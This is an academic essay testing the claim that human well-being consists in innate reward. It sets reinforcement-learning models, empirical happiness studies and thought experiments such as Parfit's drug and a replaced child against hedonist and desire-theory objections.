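The available evidence does not settle whether the absence of sex makes people unhappy. In *Mental Health and Interpersonal Functioning in Self-Identified Asexual Men and Women*, Yule, Brotto and Gorzalka (2013) found signs of more mental health problems among asexual people than among heterosexual people. But asexual people face stigma and may have trouble finding partners who want the same kind of relationship. Either could make them unhappy even if the absence of sex did not. We would need to compare asexual people who face these difficulties with those who do not.

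In the national survey that Muise and colleagues analysed, single people who had a lot of sex were no happier than those who had none. Most of them presumably were not asexual, so sex should have been rewarding for them. Casual sex may bring regret or anxiety that cancels out the benefit for some people. Whatever the explanation, how often someone has sex is a poor guide to their happiness unless we also know whom they have it with.

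Drugs that imitate the gut hormone GLP-1, such as semaglutide, reduce appetite. In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults with Overweight or Obesity*, Wilding and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,961 adults to injections of semaglutide or a placebo for 68 weeks. Those on the drug lost about 15% of their weight, compared with about 2% on the placebo, and reported a greater improvement in physical functioning. Because the assignment was random, we can be fairly confident that the drug caused both changes.

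It is less clear what this means for food as a reward. Climbing stairs more easily is good for people whether or not they still look forward to dinner, and the benefits of weight loss could hide a real loss of enjoyment. The need-based model can also easily explain the result, since someone who is less hungry has less need for relief. The trial mainly challenges the simple idea that a life with more eating is better. To test whether food reward itself matters, researchers would have to compare people whose weight and health changed by the same amount but whose enjoyment of food changed by different amounts.

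### What an indicator needs

Most of these studies find correlations, and the weak claim doesn't require causation. A low number of shared meals could help us identify people whose lives are going badly, even if unhappiness were its only cause.

Giving someone more reward improves their life only if the reward causes the improvement. The only experiment in this section that tried to increase a primary reward tried to get couples to have sex more often. It found no benefit, and the couples enjoyed sex less. They were mostly happy people who already had sex fairly often, so the result does not rule out a benefit for people who are lonely or deprived. It does suggest that people can have sex more often without their well-being rising.

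On balance, the evidence supports a modest version of the weak claim. Having very little food or company is a fairly good sign that something is wrong, as is having very little sex for people in relationships. Having more of these than most people is a much less reliable sign that a life is going especially well, though company may be an exception. None of these studies includes anyone whose life comes close to the highest possible score, so they cannot test the weak claim for such lives.

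## The hedonist's objection: reward is not pleasure

Researchers who ask people how they feel treat food, sex and company as possible causes of well-being, and good feelings as a rough measure of well-being itself. Hedonists think this is the right way round. A good dinner benefits people because they enjoy it. If the brain registered a dinner as rewarding but nobody enjoyed it, it would do them no good, except perhaps by leading to pleasure later. Their argument against the strong claim, that well-being consists in reward, goes like this:

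1. Only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life better or worse for the person living it.
2. Reward is a quantity that trains behaviour.
3. Reward and pleasure can come apart.
4. So reward is at best a proxy for well-being.

The second premise is hardly in dispute, because Butlin defines a reward function by its role in learning. But the premise doesn't settle whether the quantity that trains behaviour is also pleasure, so the argument depends on the other two.

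### Whether only experience matters

In *Hedonism Reconsidered*, Crisp (2003) defends the first premise by describing a woman who writes a great novel, makes scientific advances and has all the virtues, but takes no pleasure in any of it. Perhaps a sense of duty keeps her going. Crisp doubts that this life has any value for her.

Most people would agree that something vital is missing, but the case shows at most that a good life needs pleasure. Perhaps the novel benefits its author only if she enjoys writing it, and the benefit then comes from both the novel and the enjoyment. Crisp asks why the novel could not then benefit her without the enjoyment. His question is not decisive, because some things contribute only in combination. A punchline isn't funny without the set-up, but that doesn't mean the set-up supplies all the humour.

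But the objection to the strong claim works even if only part of the premise is true. Suppose Crisp's novelist is well fed, has plenty of company and receives strong reward signals all day, but still feels nothing. Her score is very high, so the strong claim implies that her life is excellent. Even people who reject hedonism will find that hard to believe. If Weber and her co-authors are right that the main reward in food comes from digestion and that eaters are unaware of it, then part of everyone's score already comes from reward they don't feel.

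### How pleasure might be related to reward

Whether such a life is possible depends on what pleasure is. Sizer (2013), in *The Two Facets of Pleasure*, points out that a tasty meal, a walk on the beach at sunset and an engrossing novel are all pleasant, but that it is difficult to find a sensation they share. Some philosophers therefore define pleasure by people's attitudes. Crisp defends a version in which a pleasure is an experience that someone desires, while having it, because of how it feels. Critics reply that this reverses the explanation, since people welcome a back rub because it is pleasant. Sizer adds that mice seem capable of pleasure, though they probably cannot form thoughts like "I am glad that this is happening". She concludes that the two approaches converge on a basic positive marker that many animals share.

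That sounds a lot like a reward signal, and the philosopher Carolyn Morillo argued that it is one. On her theory, pleasure is the reward event in the brain, which meals and novels have in common even if people cannot pick it out by introspection. If she is right, the third premise is false. The life with the most reward signals would also be the most pleasant, so a hedonist and a defender of the reward account would recommend the same life, provided they both counted the signals rather than the food and company that normally cause them.

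Alternatively, pleasure may be only one of the things that people find rewarding. Suppose an hour in a hot bath gives a reward of 5 because it is pleasant, while an hour of a compulsive phone game gives 6, although the player hardly enjoys it. If these rewards stayed fixed, someone who wanted the most reward would play the game and skip the bath. A high-reward life would contain pleasure only where nothing else gave more reward.

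The philosopher Timothy Schroeder, whose theory of desire ties desires to reward, holds that pleasure represents a change in how well a person's desires are being satisfied, compared with what they expected. This representation can be wrong, as when a drug makes someone feel that everything is going wonderfully. If Schroeder is right, the life with the highest total reward could contain rather little pleasure. A person with plenty of food and company would feel pleasure while their situation was improving by more than they expected, but much less once they had got used to it.

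### Wanting and liking

The best-known evidence that reward and pleasure are distinct comes from the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, whose work Sizer describes. Berridge argues that the brain's dopamine pathways, which researchers used to call a "pleasure circuit", produce *wanting*, which makes things attractive and drives animals to pursue them. *Liking*, the positive reaction to having the thing, depends more on pathways that use opioids, the brain's own morphine-like chemicals.

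A rat that likes a sweet taste sticks out its tongue and licks its paws. When researchers give rats a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, the rats stop looking for food and even stop eating food in front of them. But if someone puts sweet food in their mouths, they react just as happily as before. Rats that have permanently lost crucial dopamine neurons will also starve while surrounded by good food, yet they show normal signs of liking it when somebody feeds them.

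According to Berridge, addiction is the reverse case. Some drugs make dopamine neurons oversensitive, so that a smell or a familiar room can set off an intense craving, even though the addict usually enjoys the drug less and less. Sizer also reports a study in which Fischman and Foltin (1992) let recovering addicts choose between infusions of salt water and very weak cocaine. The participants said they could not tell the two apart and believed both were salt water, but they chose the cocaine far more often. They may have felt something too faint to report, but if not, the cocaine changed their behaviour without giving them pleasure.

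These results clearly separate pleasure from motivation, but less clearly from reward. In reinforcement learning terms, wanting resembles V, the learned value of what is coming, while liking resembles r, the reward itself. A rat without dopamine may have lost V and kept r. We can describe addiction in the same way. Suppose a dose gives a reward of 1, but the drug also acts directly on the dopamine system and adds 1 to the prediction error every time. V then rises until it reaches 2, so the addict wants the drug twice as much as its reward justifies. The return adds up r and does not include V, so a defender of the reward account can agree with the hedonist that craving does the addict no good.

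The rats that learned to prefer a flavour because of sugar in their stomachs are better evidence for the third premise, since that sugar counts as a reward on Butlin's definition. The rats may have found the feeling in their stomachs pleasant, but if people learn from digestion in the same way without noticing, then some reward is not pleasure.

Berridge distinguishes two systems, wanting and liking, and hedonists have to decide which they care about. If pleasure were wanting, an addict would enjoy craving a drug. If it is only liking, as Berridge seems to think, then looking forward to a holiday is not a pleasure, which also seems wrong. Sizer answers that pleasure normally involves both systems working together. Crisp treats desiring, wanting and liking an experience as interchangeable, but an addict may want the experience of a drug without liking it. Crisp's version of hedonism would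 do better to use liking.

### A reward that everyone expects

Even if reward and pleasure normally go together, people get used to things. Suppose a woman gets a reward of 1 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, she expects a return of 10. Then her reward unexpectedly rises to 10 at every step and stays there. Her prediction error is

δ = 10 + 0.9V − V = 10 − 0.1V

As in the example of the mouse, she adds all of δ to V each time.

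| Step after the rise | Reward | V beforehand | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Second | 10 | 19 | 8.1 |
| Third | 10 | 27.1 | 7.3 |
| Tenth | 10 | 65.1 | 3.5 |
| Eventually | 10 | 100 | 0 |

Once she fully expects the higher reward, δ is zero, just as it was when her reward was 1, even though her return is now ten times as large. If her reward then fell back to 1, δ would be 1 + 90 − 100 = −9, although she used to get the same reward without disappointment.

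Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define an agent's happiness as δ and its pleasure as r. In their example, Mary gets a free drink on a plane and then hears that the engines have failed. The drink is a reward, but V has fallen sharply, so she is unhappy. They also prove that an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero, because good and bad luck cancel out on average. They think this fits the "hedonic treadmill", people's tendency to return to their usual level of happiness after events such as a lottery win. But they admit that it does not explain why some people's usual level is higher than others'.

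If happiness were simply δ, a hedonist would have to say that nobody benefits from a reliable supply of dinners. The women in Texas rated dinner highly in their diaries even though they presumably expected it, which gives some reason to doubt that happiness is simply δ.

### The happiness equation

To find out how expectations affect happiness, Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, asked 26 people in a brain scanner to make 150 choices between a sure amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, the participants rated how happy they were at that moment. The researchers explained the ratings with this equation:

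Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

Each sum runs over all the choices j up to the current one, t. CR is the sure amount of money, if the person chose it. EV is the average value of the gamble, if they chose that instead, and RPE is the gamble's outcome minus that average. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ measure how much each of these matters, and w₀ is the person's baseline. Here γ is a forgetting factor, not a discount factor. It averaged 0.61, so winning £1 five choices ago had about 8% of the effect of winning it just now.

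All three weights were positive on average, and the weight on surprise, w₃, was larger than w₂. Choosing a gamble that pays either £2 or nothing, with an average value of £1, adds w₂ to happiness. Winning then adds w₃, while getting nothing subtracts w₃ and leaves the person less happy than before the choice. Getting nothing would have made them happier if the alternative had been losing £2. In a version of the experiment that hid some outcomes, people were happier after choosing a gamble with a good average value even if they never found out whether they had won.

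Participants earned an average of £28.51 during the task, but ended it no happier than they began. Rutledge and colleagues found the same pattern of weights in 18,420 people who played a version on their phones for points. *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (Vanhasbroeck and colleagues, 2021) reports a preregistered replication of the study, and FORRT, a project that tracks replications, lists it as successful.

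Rutledge and colleagues conclude that happiness reflects whether things are going better than expected rather than how well they are going. But their equation implies that a constant reward would also make people happier for as long as it continued. Someone who received a sure £1 every time would gain w₁ × 1/(1 − 0.61), or about 2.6 times w₁, in happiness. The experiment did not test this, because the sure amounts varied and a good one could be a pleasant surprise.

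Daswani and Leike analysed the phone data and found that a model based on δ had an average correlation of 0.56 with people's ratings, compared with 0.60 for the happiness equation and 0.59 for a model based on accumulated reward. They call this inconclusive. The expected reward was close to zero, so a reward and a surprise were nearly the same thing.

*Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) uses a task that separates the two better. In each round, 75 participants bet on one of two racing cars. They could see how many points each car would earn them if it won, which varied at random, but had to learn from experience which car was more likely to win. In one version the same car won about 80% of the time throughout, and in the other the two cars' odds swapped every 20 races.

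The researchers compared two kinds of surprise. Surprise about winning is 1 for a win or 0 for a loss, minus the estimated chance of a win. It is 0.2 when a car with an 80% chance wins 50 points, and 0.7 when a car with a 30% chance wins 5 points. Surprise about points also depends on the size of the prize, so it is greater for the 50-point win (10 points more than expected, compared with 3.5). The table shows how much of the variation in happiness each model explained.

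| What the model uses | Steady odds | Changing odds |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise about points | 38% | 39% |
| Surprise about winning | 50% | 44% |
| Surprise about winning, and the estimated chance of a win | 58% | 62% |
| Only whether each bet won or lost | 57% | 63% |

The participants clearly took the number of points into account when they chose a car, but it had little effect on how they felt, which supports the hedonist. The last row weakens the claim in the other half of the paper's title, since a model that ignores expectations and learning did about as well as the best one that includes them. Blain and Rutledge also expect the size of a reward to affect happiness in tasks where people have to learn that size.

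Participants received £10 for taking part, so a big prize in points may not have meant much to them. Points and money are also learned rewards. With a primary reward such as food, it would be more surprising if a hungry person felt no better after a full meal than after a mouthful.

### Why an agent might be built to stay dissatisfied

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, used simulations to ask why anyone would get used to good things or compare them with something better. They gave artificial agents a reward function with three parts:

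f = w₁ r + w₂ (r − Q) + w₃ (r − ρ)

r is the objective reward, such as 1 for being at the food. Q is the value the agent has learned to expect from its action, and ρ (rho) is an aspiration level, the standard the agent compares its reward with. The agents learned from f, but the researchers judged them by how much r they collected. The researchers searched for the best weights in a small maze, once with food that stayed in place and once with food that moved every 1,250 steps.

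| What the agent learns from | Food collected when it stays put (2,500 steps) | Food collected when it moves (5,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Food alone | 1,322 | 840 |
| Food compared with expectations | 1,447 | 1,483 |
| Food compared with an aspiration level | 2,097 | 2,669 |
| Both comparisons | 2,067 | 2,846 |

An aspiration level helps because it makes the agent explore. If the aspiration level ρ is 0.95, a place without food gives a reward of −0.95, so the agent prefers places it has not tried yet, which still have a value of 0. When the food moves, an agent that learned only from food keeps waiting at the old spot because it has learned a high value for it. An agent with a high aspiration level soon leaves, because finding no food there gives it a large negative reward.

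Dubey and colleagues then treat f as the agent's happiness, though they acknowledge that this is simplistic. An agent that learns only from comparison with expectations soon gets used to the food. With w₂ = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, its expectation, Q, settles at 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Its subjective reward is then only about 0.01 per step, though its objective reward is still 1. The agents that collected the most food tended to be moderately unhappy. Those with very low aspirations were happy but did badly. An agent with an aspiration level of −0.1 gets 0.1 for standing in an empty corner, so it will probably never find the food.

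The simulations show that such a reward function can be useful, but they don't show that people have one. There is some evidence that people do compare their rewards with other people's. *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues, 2016) found that people were less happy on average when they and a partner received unequal rewards. This held even when they got more than their partner, which a simple aspiration level would not predict.

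If our innate reward function contains terms like these, then r in the standard theory already includes the effects of habit and comparison. That is a serious problem for the reward account, because the easiest way to raise someone's score would be to lower their standards. A person who expected nothing and aspired to nothing could score well in an empty room. Hedonists face a milder version of this problem. Rutledge and colleagues suggest that passengers would be quite cheerful about a one-hour delay if the airline had first warned them of a 50% chance of a six-hour one. If the passengers' relief outweighed their earlier worry, the hedonist has to say that the warning did them some good, even though they still arrive an hour late.

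### The mollusc and the oyster

Hedonists also have to explain why some pleasures seem to matter more than others. In Plato's *Philebus* (21), Socrates asks Protarchus whether he would be content to spend his whole life enjoying the greatest pleasures. Protarchus says that he would need nothing else. Socrates then asks him to imagine that life without memory, knowledge, true belief or the ability to reason. Socrates says it would be the life of a mollusc, because Protarchus could not remember past pleasures, look forward to new ones or even realise that he was enjoying himself.

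This objection is even stronger against the reward account, because the mollusc at least feels pleasure, which reward does not guarantee. A defender could reply that people need memory and reasoning to obtain their rewards, and that learning may be innately rewarding. The first reply would fail if someone else supplied all the rewards, and the second helps only if progress in learning is a primary reward.

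The long-lived oyster raises a similar problem about quantity. In Crisp's version, an angel lets an unborn soul choose between the oyster's life and the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will be successful, cheerful and popular and die at 77. If Haydn gets 100 units of pleasure a year and the oyster gets 1, the oyster's total will exceed Haydn's after 7,700 years.

Discounting would prevent this. If γ is 0.9 per year, the oyster's total can never exceed 10, while Haydn's is nearly 1,000. But the year Haydn turned 65, when he was working on *The Creation*, would count only about a thousandth as much as his first year. On the need-based model, neither the oyster nor Haydn can accumulate reward forever, and the two would tie if they started and finished with equal needs.

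Mill counts one pleasure as higher in quality than another if people who know both "would not resign it for any quantity of the other pleasure". He still faces a dilemma, because higher quality seems to be either more pleasantness or something other than pleasure.

Crisp thinks a hedonist can accept that no amount of one pleasure makes up for losing another. He imagines a woman who has enjoyed both an ice-cold lemonade and *Pride and Prejudice*. She says that no amount of lemonade would make up for losing the enjoyment of the novel's wit, syntax and portrayal of character. These qualities explain why she enjoys the book so much, but only the enjoyment makes reading it good for her.

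The angel could also offer to change the soul's desires so that it would intensely want the oyster's pleasures throughout its life. Crisp accepts that a hedonist must then say the oyster's life would be better. He suggests that this seems wrong to us partly because we judge it with our present desires, and partly because we think creativity is valuable in itself. The first explanation is reasonable. The second would help the hedonist only if creativity could be valuable without being good for the creative person, which objective list theorists deny.

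Crisp's defence of the novel is hard to apply to the reward account, because Jane Austen's syntax is not a primary reward. Enough lemonade will give more total reward than the book, unless the reward from lemonade runs out.

### Replies for the reward account

A defender could reject the hedonist's first premise and say that real food and real friends matter whether or not anyone enjoys them. Many philosophers would agree about friends, but for reasons other than friends being innately rewarding, so this reply does not support the claim that reward is what makes things good for people.

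Another option is to count only rewards that people consciously like. This excludes the addict's craving, unnoticed digestion and the novelist who feels nothing, but it is very close to hedonism, with the added restriction that the pleasure must come from an innate source. The man who joined a chess club for the company may come to enjoy chess itself, but that enjoyment would not count, and it is hard to see why the origin of a pleasure should matter so much.

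The most promising reply is to accept the hedonist's conclusion and keep only the weak claim. Reward can still be a useful proxy for pleasure, since people usually like food, sex and company when they get them. Anyone who relied on this proxy would have to check that people still liked what they were getting, particularly when someone was deliberately trying to increase the reward. The couples in Loewenstein's experiment, for example, came to enjoy sex less.

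## The desire theorist's objection: people want more than they are built to find rewarding

Desire theorists object that the reward account of welfare leaves out most of what people want. A mathematician may want to prove Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes), a lawyer may want justice for a stranger, and a mother may want her daughter to be happy. They want these things for their own sake, but none of these things is on the short list of innate rewards. If getting what we want for its own sake makes our lives go better, then the reward account omits part of well-being.

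This argument requires only that satisfying some of these desires is good for the person. *Desire-Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Heathwood, 2005) sets out a full desire theory. It counts only basic desires, so someone who turns on a CD player just to hear the Pixies benefits from the music but not from pressing the button. Satisfying a desire raises welfare by an amount equal to the desire's intensity, and frustrating it lowers welfare by that amount. The person must also still want the thing when they get it, so a man who becomes famous after he has stopped wanting fame gains nothing.

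### A replacement child

Suppose Clara has a six-year-old daughter, Mia, and each hour they spend together gives Clara a reward of 5. A stranger offers to exchange Mia for an equally affectionate girl of the same age, who will also give Clara 5 an hour. He promises that Mia will be equally happy in her new home, and he has a drug that will spare Clara any grief. If Clara can expect to spend 20,000 hours with either girl, her total reward is 100,000 whether she accepts or refuses. If the new girl gave her 5.1 an hour, accepting would raise the total by 2,000.

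The strong claim that well-being consists in reward implies that Clara would lose nothing by accepting an equally rewarding girl in Mia's place, and that she would be better off accepting a slightly more rewarding one. Hardly any parent would agree. A desire theorist can explain this by pointing out that Clara wants Mia in her life, and no other girl can satisfy that desire.

However, wanting something badly does not show that getting it is good for you. Heathwood discusses a case from Overvold (1980), in which a father who is not rich kills himself and makes it look like an accident, so that his life insurance will pay for his four sons to go to college. He has thought it over carefully and this is what he most wants, but he is plainly sacrificing his own good for theirs. A theory that adds up satisfied desires over a lifetime can allow for this, because he would have satisfied many more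 desires if he had lived. Perhaps Clara would likewise be turning down a deal that is good for her, out of loyalty to Mia.

A defender of the reward account could borrow one of Heathwood's own arguments. He thinks a man who spends his life counting blades of grass may be well off, and that his life lacks excellence, which is different from welfare. Similarly, the exchange might leave Clara with less love but no less welfare. But the man who counts grass has what he wants most, and Clara would have lost what she wants most. Parents whose child disappears usually think something terrible has happened to themselves as well as to the child, and few would say a drug that stopped their grief had put it right.

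Desire theories do not always imply that replacing Mia would be bad for Clara either. Heathwood's preferred version counts only satisfactions that the person is aware of, so it implies that Clara loses nothing if the stranger exchanges the girls without her noticing. He also describes a billionaire who offers someone a new city, career and circle of friends that don't appeal to them, along with a pill that will gradually make them want it all. If Clara took such a pill, she would come to want the new girl, and adding up her satisfied desires could then favour the exchange.

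### Love and science as means

One reply to the desire theorist is that people learn wants like Clara's from innate rewards, and that these wants help them get those rewards. Perhaps Mia's touch was rewarding from the start, and Clara came to value Mia because Mia predicted it. A mathematician may have come to love proofs because making progress in learning is rewarding. If so, the reward account already includes any benefit people get from love and science, as part of the reward these bring.

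De Font-Reaulx objects that this view makes love and science mere means to innate rewards. Philosophers have long made the same complaint about psychological hedonism, the theory that people only pursue their own pleasure.

The first half of the reply can be true without the second. Clara may have learned to love Mia because of the rewards without loving her for their sake. If her love were only a forecast of reward, it should fade when the rewards stop. With a reward of 5 at every step and a discount factor of 0.9, Clara's learned value for being with Mia settles at 50. Suppose Mia becomes a sullen teenager and the reward drops to 0. The first prediction error is 0 + 45 − 50 = −5, so the value falls to 45. It keeps falling by a tenth at each step and is about 6 after twenty steps. Some parents do give up on difficult children, but many go on loving them for years. Those parents may still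 expect better times, so their persistence makes the forecast theory less plausible but doesn't refute it.

A defender might instead say that the account concerns what benefits Clara, not her reasons for loving Mia. Someone can play tennis because she loves the game, even though the exercise is what benefits her heart. This answers the charge that the account turns love into a means, but it doesn't solve the problem raised by the stranger's offer. Any other sport that gives the same exercise is just as good for the heart, and by the same reasoning any other child who gives the same reward would be just as good for Clara.

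### How one particular thing becomes rewarding

A better reply is that Mia herself has become a source of reward. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada describes how attachment works through the example of a fan of the Detroit Lions, an American football team. The fan has no innate liking for the Lions, but he does have an innate basis for attachment, which here includes companionship with his father and friends and the sight of athletic skill. Through these he becomes attached to the team. The team itself then triggers reward signals, and he can learn to value other things from them.

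Sripada suggests latent variable learning as a decent first account of how this works. In this kind of learning, a system infers something it cannot observe directly from what it can. The fan's brain might treat "the Lions" as whatever caused all those happy Sundays, and Clara's brain might treat Mia as the particular person behind a familiar face, voice and smell.

If Clara is attached to Mia, the stranger cannot immediately offer an equally rewarding girl, however affectionate she is. But Clara might become attached to the new girl in time. Suppose the new girl gives an average reward of 3 for the first 1,000 hours and 5.2 for the remaining 19,000. The total is 3,000 + 98,800 = 101,800, more than the 100,000 Clara would get by keeping Mia. The account avoids this result only if the old attachment lasts and Mia's absence goes on hurting. The attachment might well last, since Harlow's monkeys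 still rushed to their cloth mothers after six months apart. But the stranger's drug would remove the hurt, and the exchange would again give Clara more reward than keeping Mia.

Attachment also makes it less clear what counts as innate. Sripada says that a "prespecified reward function" is shorthand for the innate basis together with the attachments it leads to. If rewards from attachments count towards welfare, the short list of primary rewards becomes open-ended and could include a football team. This makes the reward account more plausible, because particular people now matter. But it also means that a boy whose father supported a team that always loses will have a worse life, other things being equal, than one whose father supported the champions. Desire theorists have to say something similar about people who want what they cannot get.

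Some of what people care about may not come from attachment. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz considers the theory that to value something is to experience reward in situations connected with its existence or well-being. She argues that this is incomplete, using the example of Masha, who grew up as a religious Jew and became an atheist. Masha no longer believes in the dietary laws, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy, where someone else might ask whether to have something spicy. Aronowitz thinks that some of Masha's old values survive in how she divides up her options. She may be right, but Masha probably wouldn't be better off for keeping meat and dairy apart, since she neither wants to nor believes that she should.

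### Reward from acquired goals

The goal-based view, on which reward comes from achieving acquired goals, explains Clara's case more directly. If Clara's goal is for Mia to flourish, Mia's doing well is rewarding and another girl's doing well is not, or at least not in the same way. Proofs and justice can be rewards too. But the view still faces de Font-Reaulx's regress, because something has to guide people in learning their first goals.

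Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes a way to stop this regress. His agent chooses its own reward function by choosing a goal, and gets a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. It chooses among goals by how much better than expected things are likely to go if it pursues them. More exactly, it uses the expected discounted sum of its prediction errors:

U = E[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …]

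When we add the errors up, the agent's estimates for the states in between cancel, just as the drives did in the need-based model. What remains is

U = V − V̂

V is the true value of pursuing the goal from where the agent is now, and V̂ is the agent's current estimate of it. The agent is drawn to goals that will turn out better than it thinks. The table gives invented numbers for a woman choosing how to spend her weekend.

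| Goal | True value | Her estimate | Expected prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish a crossword that she always finishes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Learn to juggle | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Win a tournament that she is overconfident about | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |

She should learn to juggle. As she succeeds, her estimate will catch up with the true value, and the goal will lose its appeal. She can't look up the true values, so she also needs a way to predict which goals will surprise her.

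Gershman argues that an agent that picks its own rewards can't easily cheat this rule by making everything rewarding, because it would come to expect reward everywhere and its prediction errors would fall to zero. He also cites evidence that people like things to improve. For example, they prefer payments that rise over time to payments that fall, even when the rising payments add up to less money. This fits his theory, though people might also like a rising income because it feels like a sign of success.

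The regress stops because the attraction to pleasant surprises is part of the agent's design, not a goal it has acquired. Sripada points out that, in general, if an agent uses a higher-order reward function to choose among ordinary ones, its designer or its biology must have supplied the higher-order function. The goal-based view therefore still depends on innate reward, but the innate part can be much more abstract than a list of food, sex and company, so a person could end up with almost any goal.

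As an account of welfare, Gershman's rule has the awkward consequence that Clara should look for another goal once she fully expects her daughter Mia to be happy. Suppose Mia is happy every day, so that Clara's goal gives a reward of 1 at every step. With γ = 0.9, the goal's value is 10, but once Clara fully expects this, her expected prediction error is 0. Gershman considers this an advantage in a maze, since there is no point in staying at the exit to relive the victory, but that reasoning doesn't carry over to a daughter's happiness. He also describes a mixed rule that gives some weight to value itself. If that weight is 0.2, Mia's happiness would still count for 2, though it would have counted for more when Clara was less sure of it.

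*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) goes further and does without a separate reward function. It defines a goal as a preference among distributions of experience, that is, sets of probabilities for what the agent might do and observe. A goal determines which differences between experiences matter. If someone only wants to get to the park, all routes there are equivalent, but if they also want coffee, the routes that pass a café form a separate group. This is a natural way to think about goals, but it has trouble accounting for a mother's love. If the stranger could find a girl whom Clara would never be able to distinguish from Mia, Clara would do and observe the same things with either girl. Her goal, so defined, could not favour one girl over the other, although she wants Mia.

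### Desire as a state of the reward system

Some philosophers think that desire and reward, which we have so far treated as separate, are the same thing. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, explains a theory that Timothy Schroeder developed and later defended with Nomy Arpaly. On their theory, to want something for its own sake is for your brain to treat it as a reward, so that it sets off reward learning. They describe Juan, an inexperienced dancer who matches his partner's step and sees her smile. If the smile makes his brain more likely to repeat the step, then Juan wanted the smile or something it stood for, such as her approval.

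The theory can explain how someone could act to bring something about without wanting it. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he sees, although he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. He doesn't seem to want the radios on. Arpaly and Schroeder can say that this is because turning on a radio is not a reward for him.

If nobody can want something for its own sake unless it is a reward for them, the dispute between desire theory and the reward account becomes much narrower. Everything the brain treats as a reward counts for the desire theorist, while only innate rewards count on the reward account. The two also differ on what it takes to succeed. Clara's brain responds to how things seem to her, so a forged letter from Mia's school could give her the reward, but only Mia's actually doing well could give her what she wants.

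Pober thinks that Arpaly and Schroeder have picked the wrong part of the reward system. The system keeps track of the reward a person is receiving now and the reward they expect soon, and Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with the first. Pober gives two examples against this:

- Marge is disgusted by the thought of frog legs, tries them out of politeness and loves them.
- Homer remembers adoring Milky Way bars as a child. His mouth waters as he unwraps one, but he finds it far too sweet.

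The original theory seems to imply that Marge wanted frog legs all along and that Homer did not want the Milky Way. Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that Marge had always wanted things that taste like chicken, without knowing that frog legs do. It is simpler to say that Homer wanted the Milky Way and Marge didn't yet want the frog legs, which follows if desires are states of *expected* reward.

Pober's main argument is that desires make people act to get things, so they have to be active before people have those things. The brain's response to received reward comes too late for that. This is a good argument about what moves people to act, but it doesn't follow that expected reward is also what matters for welfare.

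If Pober is right, desire corresponds roughly to V and reward to r, so the two differ whenever a person expects more or less reward than they get. Homer's case need not trouble a desire theorist, because his desire disappears at the first bite and Heathwood counts only desires that last until the person gets the thing. Addiction is a harder case. The addict in the previous section wanted a drug with a value of 2 although each dose gave a reward of only 1, and experience never corrected the mistake. A theory that measures benefit by the strength of desire will count each dose as twice as beneficial as its reward warrants.

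### Cases where reward may judge better

*What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984) gives a purer example. Someone offers to addict you to a drug. Every morning you will wake with an extremely strong desire for an injection. The injection will be neither pleasant nor painful. You will have free supplies for life, so you can always satisfy the desire before it starts to hurt. Most people would see no benefit in this. But if the desire has an intensity of 10, satisfying it every day adds 3,650 points a year to a simple sum of satisfied desires weighted by intensity.

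The reward account gives a much better answer. If the injection brings no innate reward, it adds nothing to the score. Even if we treat the craving as a bodily need, creating and then relieving it brings no net reward in the need-based model. But heroin probably does count as an innate reward, so in that case the account would have to rely on the harm the drug does later.

Desire theorists can respond by counting only what a person wants for their life as a whole, or for a large part of it. Parfit prefers this "global" theory, as Heathwood (2020) notes in a guide to Parfit's text. You probably do not want a life that includes an addiction, so on this theory satisfying its daily cravings does not help you.

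People also adjust their desires to hard circumstances. A woman who grew up in a poor family that fed the boys first and did not send girls to school might now want only one meal a day and no education, and get both. It would be strange to conclude that her life is going well. Heathwood's simple theory can partly explain why, because a person with few and weak desires cannot score highly even if she satisfies them all. But if she has come to want her modest life very strongly, her score could be high.

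Her body still registers hunger, whatever she has learned to want. Innate reward is most useful here because it can reveal a deprivation she no longer complains about. It is less useful for her schooling, where the answer depends on whether learning is innately rewarding, and the list does not include being treated as her brothers' equal. Innate signals may also adapt. In Tomova's study, participants who were lonelier to begin with craved company less after a day alone. If reward depends on a person's aspirations, as in some of Dubey and colleagues' simulations, a hard life could reduce the signal as well as the desire.

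### Better-informed desires

Many desire theorists would count the desires the woman would have if she were fully informed, rather than her actual desires. She has never been to school, so she doesn't know what she is missing.

Heathwood thinks this is often unnecessary. Suppose a thirsty man wants to drink from a river and does not know that the water will make him ill. Satisfying his thirst is good in itself, but the illness frustrates so many of his desires that he is worse off overall. His actual desires, including the later ones, are enough to show this. The reward account can treat the case the same way, since the water is rewarding and the sickness is punishing. But this reply doesn't work for the woman, because she may never develop the desires that would reveal her loss.

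Informed desires raise their own problem, because a life designed for your fully informed self might be unbearable for you as you are. James Griffin observed that he might love caviar if he were fully informed, but that giving him caviar now would do him no favour. Peter Railton's version avoids this problem by asking what your fully informed self would want *for you as you actually are*. That self would know that you dislike caviar and would presumably want you to have something else.

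Railton's version handles the earlier cases well. Clara's informed self would surely want her to keep Mia. The informed self of someone considering Parfit's drug would see no point in the injections, and the informed self of the woman who missed school would probably want her to have a chance to learn. Innate reward handles the drug case about as well, but it handles Clara's case worse and the school case less reliably.

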